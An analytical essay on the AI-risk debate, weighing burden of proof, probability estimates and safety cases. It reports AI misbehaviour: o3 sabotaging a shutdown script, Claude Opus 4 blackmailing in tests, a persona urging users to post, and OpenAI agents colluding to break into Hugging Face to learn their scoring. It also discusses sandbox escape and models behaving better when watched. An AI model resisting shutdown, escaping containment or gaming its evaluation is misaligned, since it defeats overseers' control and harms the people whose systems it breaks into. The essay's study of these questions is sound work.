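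In a reply to the essay, S.K. gives examples that seem less human. GPT-4o developed a persona obsessed with spirals that urged users to post messages about it on Reddit. Grok played Hitler after only a badly written instruction from its developers not to avoid politically incorrect claims, and hardly any ordinary person would respond that way. S.K. adds that human drives wouldn't be very reassuring, since humans have committed genocide.

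This argument is flawed because neither side said in advance what would count as alien. Language models learn from human writing, so even a very strange motive would probably come out in human words and familiar plots. People have also done so many odd things that almost any behaviour has a human precedent. Plenty of people have founded mystical movements, for example, so someone who thinks the AI has human drives could say the spirals fit that view too. A better test would compare the circumstances as well as the behaviour. If a small change in an instruction produces a reaction that it would hardly ever produce in people, then the AI differs from us in a way that matters, even if some person has reacted the same way.

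The list also creates a difficulty for Yudkowsky and Soares. They say that a friendly chatbot is poor evidence of good motives, because its developers repeatedly trained it to sound friendly. But if bad behaviour raises our confidence in their theory, good behaviour has to lower it. Suppose someone gives the theory a 50% chance and thinks a new model is equally likely to behave well or badly in some test. If bad behaviour would raise their confidence to 60%, good behaviour must lower it to 40%, because the two possible levels have to average 50%. If good behaviour was almost certain beforehand, it should still lower their confidence, but only slightly.

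Barnett and colleagues make the same point using the example of a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The cookies could be part of a plot to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence. This is a good reply to anyone who treats friendliness as a sign of deception. However, we trust the coworker partly because people have brought food to offices countless times and almost never poisoned anyone. We have no such record for AIs that could get away with taking over. S.K. notes that no known model could survive without people or seize power, so a model with hostile aims would gain nothing by acting on them yet.

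### Training, evolution and the one try

The book's case for alien goals relies on a comparison with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, but it produced people who like ice cream, which would have been hard to predict. Barnett and colleagues answer that evolution could only adjust genes, which contain none of what a person learns during life. Gradient descent directly adjusts every connection in a network. They think it resembles human learning more than it resembles evolution, and that people mostly learn what their culture teaches. For example, a child who grows up where everyone thinks lending money at interest is immoral will very probably think so too.

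S.K. objects that cultures have also tried to teach people not to have sex outside marriage, with much less success. The argument from fine control also has a simpler problem. The training algorithm could adjust every parameter of the CoinRun agent, and the agent still ran past the coin. Fine control lets developers fit the examples they train on, but it doesn't determine what the system will do where those examples leave several possibilities open. Barnett and colleagues have shown that evolution is a poor guide to how far training will miss its target, but they haven't shown that training will hit it.

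Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that people will get only one try. Engineers can test their ideas on AIs that are too weak to kill everyone, but the ideas have to work on the first AI that is strong enough to. Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect such a sharp line between the two. Microsoft is hard to control but can't take over the world, and they expect AIs to pass through a similar middle stage in which people can notice problems and correct them. They cite OpenAI's models, which became far more obedient between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company released them, saw what went wrong and fixed it, not because anyone solved alignment.

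One defender of the book replied that the claim was never mainly about speed. However gradually AI improves, at some point a system will be able to disempower people for the first time. This seems right, but whether earlier tests help depends on which faults show up early. Engineers who drive heavier and heavier lorries over a bridge learn very little from the lighter ones unless the bridge cracks before it collapses. An AI that misbehaves only when it expects to succeed would be like a bridge that collapses without cracking, and Yudkowsky and Soares need some reason to think that AIs will be like that.

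The comparison between GPT-1 and GPT-5 is also imperfect, because GPT-1, from 2018, was made to continue text rather than follow instructions. Much of the later improvement came from models understanding what people were asking for, and no one in this dispute doubts that a superintelligence could do that. Improvement among models that already understood their instructions is better evidence.

### Three predictions with dates

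Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *The Power of Intelligence* described how much intelligence can achieve. A later reader found several predictions in it, such as that an AI could get money, be charismatic and do interesting things over the internet without a robot body. The reader thought these predictions had aged very well but had never been falsifiable. If the models of 2025 had lacked charisma, later ones might still have acquired it. The essay was right about something many people doubted, but Barnett also expects powerful AI, so its success doesn't help decide between him and Yudkowsky.

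Omohundro made a riskier prediction in 2008. He warned that unless its designers took special precautions, even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines, copy itself, and gather resources with no regard for anyone's safety. Ordinary chess programs have done none of this. The AI agents of 2025 and 2026 are a better test because they plan their way around obstacles in the real world.

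Some AI systems have behaved roughly as Omohundro predicted. In 2025, the research group Palisade found that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes sabotaged a script that was about to shut it down, so that the model could finish its task. It did this far more often when it hadn't been told to allow the shutdown. That fits Omohundro's qualification about precautions, though o3 still sabotaged the script in some cases when it had been given the instruction.

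In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. METR, which investigated the incident in August, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

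Omohundro's argument predicts this kind of behaviour quite well. Breaking into other people's computers wasn't valuable to the agents in itself, but it could help them do well at something else. The incident gives less support to his more alarming predictions, because the apparent motive didn't involve survival or unlimited resources, and breaking into computers is much closer to the assigned work for an agent in a cybersecurity test than for an assistant that books flights.

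Barnett and colleagues can also cite the incident as support. In November 2025, they wrote that the most plausible future risks from AI were ones with direct precedents, such as flattery and reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its developers wanted. Eight months later, agents attacked a company, apparently to learn how they would be scored. Students who try to find out how an examiner marks papers have a similar motive, so the attack also fits the theory of human drives. Barnett and colleagues' statement that bad behaviour is rare fits less well, since well over half of the agents joined in. However, those agents were communicating, so their behaviour was closer to one group decision than to 700 separate ones.

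Evidence also supports their claim that developers can make models easier to direct. In May 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 was 65% less likely than Claude 3.7 Sonnet to use shortcuts and loopholes on tasks that tempt models to do so. Both models could understand their instructions, so better comprehension alone doesn't explain the improvement. Yudkowsky and Soares's theory allows for this improvement but gave no particular reason to expect it. However, Claude Opus 4 also blackmailed people in tests, and the book's list includes both blackmail and the use of shortcuts.

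Models can become more obedient on average while their worst failures become more serious. If agents misbehave in one task out of 1,000 and do a million tasks a day, they misbehave 1,000 times a day. If developers make misbehaviour ten times rarer while the number of tasks grows a hundredfold, the daily total rises to 10,000, and more capable agents can do more damage each time. Barnett and colleagues mostly draw on average behaviour, and Yudkowsky and Soares on the worst cases, so both can treat evidence from the same two years as support for their views.

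How much the break-in should change someone's mind depends on how likely it was under each theory. If someone thought the two views equally likely, and put the chance of the break-in at 60% on Yudkowsky and Soares's view and 40% on Barnett's, the incident would raise their confidence in Yudkowsky and Soares's view from 50% to 60%. If they had put the chance at 60% on both, their confidence wouldn't change. Later agents could provide a sharper test. If developers train them not to pry into how they are scored, and they stop even when the evidence available to them suggests that they are unobserved, that would favour Barnett's confidence in fixing problems as they appear. If they only get better at prying unnoticed, that would favour Yudkowsky and Soares's view.

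## Who has to be specific

Sharper tests of that kind will take time, and until then people often argue about who has the burden of proof, the duty to support a claim or give it up. Sceptics say that anyone who predicts a catastrophe has to show how it would happen. People who are worried reply that anyone who builds a machine cleverer than people has to show that it is safe.

The philosopher Douglas Walton, who studied burdens of proof in everyday arguments and in court, distinguished three ways of putting a statement forward. If you assert it, you have to defend it when somebody challenges you, but you don't if you merely suppose it for the sake of argument. If you presume it, you don't have to prove it, and other people have to go along with it until they find evidence against it, so the burden moves to whoever disagrees.

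One of Walton's examples is the rule that people should treat every gun as loaded until they have checked it. The rule applies even if most of the guns in a rack are empty, because mistaking a loaded gun for an empty one is much worse than the opposite mistake. So the person who says a gun is empty has to open it and check.

### Danger, safety and ignorance

"Advanced AI will be dangerous" and "advanced AI will be safe" are both assertions. A sceptic who finds a flaw in an argument for danger can reject that argument, but hasn't given a reason to expect safety. Lack of proof counts against a claim only if a search should have found that proof. If you search a small flat thoroughly and find no cat, there is probably no cat. But nobody can yet search a superintelligence for hostile goals, so the lack of proof that it has them doesn't count against the claim.

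Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, makes a similar complaint about a reviewer of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Harms writes that inconclusive evidence is "a problem with your body of evidence, not the ideas themselves". This is a good reply to a critic who concludes that the book is wrong, but it doesn't help an author who has to justify near-certainty. Harms accepts that a non-expert who finishes the book as pessimistic as its authors has made a mistake. Harms attributes the authors' extra confidence to years of failed attempts to find solutions, which readers can't easily check.

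Someone who says "we do not know" only to report their own ignorance doesn't need to support it, but "nobody can know" is a general claim, and anyone who makes it has to answer the arguments that others have offered. Neither statement settles what to do. For example, someone who says they don't know whether a gun is loaded, then points it at a friend and pulls the trigger, is relying on it being empty.

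People disagree about whether to presume that AI is safe or dangerous. Many new technologies that frightened people turned out to be manageable, which suggests presuming safety. But a system that nobody fully understands, and that may outwit its operators, is more like the gun. To choose a presumption, we have to compare how bad it would be to wrongly presume safety with how bad it would be to wrongly presume danger.

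### How likely a loss has to be

A precaution that costs $1 and would prevent a $100 loss saves more than it costs, on average, if the chance of the loss is above 1%. Someone who puts the chance at 5% thinks the argument for danger is probably wrong, but should still take the precaution. The reviewer Harms criticises puts the chance of extinction from misaligned AI at 2.6%, and still thinks the world should do much more to prevent it.

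A real precaution might remove only a share e of the risk p, and it might add a risk q of its own. If it costs c, it is worth taking when 100(ep − q) is greater than c.

| Precaution | Cost | Share of the risk it removes | Risk it adds | Pays if the chance of loss is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap and reliable | 1 | 100% | 0 | 1% |
| Cheap but half as effective | 1 | 50% | 0 | 2% |
| The same, with a side effect | 1 | 50% | 1% | 4% |
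| Expensive and half as effective | 10 | 50% | 0 | 20% |

The person at 5% should accept the first three and refuse the last. A general argument about AI can at best support a value for p. Anyone who proposes a precaution also has to say what it would cost, how well it would work and what side effects it might have, so they need to be specific about the policy even if they can't be specific about the AI.

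Ignorance can also be a reason to pay for evidence. Suppose the precaution costs 10 and is certain to prevent a loss of 100. If the loss has a 5% chance of happening, taking the precaution now loses 5 on average. Now suppose a study could establish for certain whether the loss is coming. There is a 5% chance the study would find that it is, and the precaution would then save 90 after its cost, so the study is worth up to 4.5. This assumes the study finishes in time, and MIRI doubts that decisive evidence about AI would arrive in time.

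### Numbers without a basis

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to the probabilities used in such calculations. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they describe two sound ways to estimate a probability. An insurer can count accidents among similar drivers, and an astronomer can combine data on thousands of small asteroid impacts with physics to estimate how often a huge one occurs. We have no similar past events or tested theory for estimating the chance that AI causes human extinction, so they regard the published figures as guesses.

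They illustrate this with the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. After AI experts and superforecasters had spent months trying to persuade one another, the experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. If the threshold for taking the cheap precaution were 1%, the typical expert would take it and the typical superforecaster wouldn't.

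Track records can't easily show whom to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a forecast below 1%. If they forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, the better forecaster needs about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of the higher score under a common scoring rule. Their forecasts differ slightly on the rarest 1% of events and match on the rest, so the average advantage is around 0.0001 per forecast, while luck moves each score by about 0.3. If both forecast the same events, much of the luck cancels out and about 100,000 forecasts would be enough, but that is still far too many. A forecaster could therefore round one-in-a-million chances up to 1% for a whole career and keep an excellent record.

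Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments shouldn't base costly policies on such figures. A government that limits people's freedom owes them an explanation they can examine. They call the burden of evidence "asymmetric" because people who want restrictions based on high estimates have to justify those estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible.

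In a comment on the essay, Aryeh Englander asks whether uncertainty is a problem for both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development would probably *increase* the risk of extinction. This is a claim about q in the table, and if nobody can estimate the risk, it needs support too. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, asks them how much the risk would rise.

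The same reply defends forecasting unusual events. Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, commentators disagreed about whether it would happen. Metaculus's combined forecast was 34% in mid-December, 45% in late January and 70% two weeks before the invasion. This is a good result, but forecasters get plenty of practice on wars and elections and soon learn whether they were right, whereas they get no such practice on human extinction.

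Still, a government that refuses to use a number has to choose a policy, and doing nothing makes sense only if the risk is below the threshold. It may not need an exact figure. If a fully effective precaution costs 0.1% of the loss it would prevent, it is worth taking when the risk is above 0.1%, and both medians in the tournament are above that. If it costs 10% of the loss, the risk must be above 10%, and neither median is. The disagreement between the two groups matters only for precautions with costs in between. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection therefore seems strongest against expensive restrictions, the policies they mainly had in mind.

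### Strong claims and strong evidence

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) applies a similar standard to belief in the hypothesis that self-improving AIs will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. In one of Bostrom's models, an AI takes 7.5 months to double its intelligence, but just before 18 months its intelligence is more than a thousand times its starting level and heading for infinity. Thorstad says advocates of the hypothesis must give many excellent reasons to expect such growth, not just show that it is possible.

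Thorstad gives some reasons for doubt. A well-known model from 1960 projected that the world's population would become infinite in 2026. Drug research supports Hanson's point that people make the easiest improvements first. US regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s.

Thorstad calls a claim extraordinary if it has a low probability before we look at the evidence for it. Suppose that probability is one in 1,000, and we then find evidence that is 20 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The probability rises to about 2%. Evidence would have to be about 1,000 times as likely to raise it to 50%. So Thorstad can be right that the claim remains unbelievable, while somebody who accepts the same figures can be right to take a precaution that is worth taking once the probability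 reaches 1%.

Much then depends on the starting figure, and people disagree about which claims are extraordinary. Someone who begins with Hanson's growth modes, in which the economy has sped up sharply several times, will find another acceleration less surprising than someone who begins with drug research. The standard also applies to optimists, since putting the chance of disaster at one in a million is also a very strong claim.

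### When asking for more is unfair

In *Beware Isolated Demands For Rigor* (Slate Star Codex, 2014), the blogger Scott Alexander imagines the Greek philosopher Heraclitus as a cattle thief in the Old West. When a rancher catches him, Heraclitus argues that nothing stays the same over time, so the cow isn't the one the rancher bought. Yet when he puts his money in the bank, he expects the banker to recognise him the next day. Alexander doesn't object to people who apply a strict standard to everything, but Heraclitus applies his only when it helps him take someone else's cow.

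In another of Alexander's examples, economists find that a minimum wage helps the economy. An official called the Science Czar asks for a stricter statistical test, then a randomised trial, then proof that nobody has hidden contrary results. Each request is sensible. Then another team finds a statistically insignificant trend in the opposite direction at six restaurants in Ohio, and the Czar declares the matter settled.

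In the dispute over AI, people on either side can demand more specificity from their opponents than from themselves. A critic does this by rejecting every argument for danger because it lacks a formal model, then predicting without one that AI will be harmless. A pessimist does it by demanding a complete plan for safe AI while offering only a sketch of the disaster. Shah made this point in reply to Yudkowsky's charge that optimists stay abstract. The remedy is to ask the person what they would accept as evidence for their own view.

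The Czar also never said in advance what would be enough. If a critic can't describe any model or experiment that would change their mind, the other side has no reason to spend five years producing one. Cowen's challenge doesn't have this fault, because he said from the beginning that he wanted a model people could test against data.

It is also unfair to ask for details that the claim doesn't depend on. A doctor can warn a smoker about lung cancer without naming the cell in which it will start. Similarly, someone who argues that people couldn't control a superintelligence doesn't have to name the company that will build it. But they do have to explain why training would give it harmful goals, because their argument depends on that step.

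An unfair demand can still point to a real fault. The economists' first study was weak, whatever the Czar's motives were. His inconsistency is a reason to distrust his conclusion about the minimum wage, but it doesn't support the economists' conclusion.

### When it is fair

Suppose somebody says there is a 95% chance that most advanced AIs would be dangerous. A critic can fairly ask what "advanced" and "dangerous" mean, since a chatbot that gives bad medical advice is dangerous in one sense. The critic can also ask how the speaker weights the AIs when saying "most", and whether the claim covers every possible design or only systems trained with current methods. The speaker can answer all of this in a few sentences without describing how any particular AI would be built.

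The 95% needs support as well. If an argument needs three premises, each at 90%, multiplying them as Carlsmith does his six steps gives only 73%. To close the gap, the speaker has to make the premises more secure, describe another route to the same conclusion, or lower the figure. People who assert something flatly invite others to rely on it, so it is reasonable to ask them for more support than if they had said "might". This applies to the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, though Harms denies that it is a claim about how confident readers should be.

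### Developers with a system to show

A company that wants to train or release an AI can give much more detail than somebody arguing about future AIs. It has the training data, the test results and the records of what the system did. It also makes a narrower claim, that its system is safe enough for a particular use, and it has chosen to expose other people to the risk. A general argument may be too weak to show that the system is dangerous but strong enough that the company should have to explain why the danger doesn't arise in its case.

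Engineers in other industries do this with a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to development as well as deployment, and takes "safe enough" to mean that the system poses no unacceptable risk.

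A simple safety case might start with the claim that a company can train a model without the model reaching the internet. The company would divide this into smaller claims: no network connection leads out of the cluster, the model can't escape from its sandbox (a sealed-off environment on the computer), and monitors would catch an attempt in time. It would then give evidence for each, such as the results of staged escapes. A critic could object that the staged attackers were weaker than the model in training, and the company would have to answer that objection.

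OpenAI began moving towards this after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, says that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The guidelines include tamper-proof records of agents' actions and limits on how far training may continue if a model recognises that it is being tested. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that they cover only frontier reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models.

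According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to staff use, and again before public release. It also used teams of its strongest models to attack its own containment, and acknowledged that the July break-in showed why it shouldn't rely on sandboxes alone. These requirements slow its releases. It had already withheld one model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems told CBS News that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised tasks (*OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*).

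On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed extending the burden to the whole industry. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that they want evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and that developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They suggest basing the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and better predictors score lower. To pass the first limit, developers would mainly have to show that people can still monitor the model.

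### Objections to putting the burden there

Altman and Brockman haven't said exactly what would count as adequate. According to InfoCom's Greek report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they also left open how anyone would enforce the limits. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's perplexity figures because the company calculated them on its own internal code. Its chief scientist accepts that figures from different laboratories are hard to compare. Without a clear standard, regulators could accept or reject every safety case according to their own sympathies.

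The company also writes its own safety case and mostly judges it. Its knowledge of the system is a good reason to make it supply the evidence, but not to let it decide whether the evidence is sufficient. Altman has said that OpenAI is "excited by ideas like independent auditors" (The Free Press Journal, *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*). Auditors could help if they had access to the same information as the company.

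A harder problem is that testing can't prove safety. If a model fails in a share r of cases, the chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − r)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. So after 10,000 tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident only that the rate is below three in 10,000, or 300 in a million. Even this assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model doesn't behave better when it detects them. The company therefore needs a general argument to infer safety in real use from its test results, and critics can question that argument's scope and assumptions as they would those of an argument for doom. OpenAI concedes that safety cases for AI will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubted that OpenAI's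 plan would be enough but thought it would be a huge improvement if carried out in full.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan object that limits on what companies may release restrict freedom. They argue that such limits burden the makers of a tool instead of the criminals who misuse it, and take useful tools away from everyone else. They would rather strengthen the defences of hospitals, power grids and other likely targets. They also ask people who want strict controls to say where they would stop, for example whether they would ban models that anyone can download. That is a fair demand, because a policy's drawbacks depend on the answer. But their point about blame applies better to misuse than to loss of control. No criminal told OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face, and only OpenAI, which was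 training and testing them, was in a position to prevent it.

Other critics say that restrictions would let China overtake the United States. OpenAI says that its pause in September had a "real competitive cost", and that it makes such decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. This is a good reason to want the same rules for every company, as Altman and Brockman do. The argument about competition, when used as an objection to safety cases, is another claim about q, the risk that a precaution adds. It is fair to ask anyone who makes it how many weeks a safety case takes, how large the American lead is, and what would happen if the lead shrank by that much.
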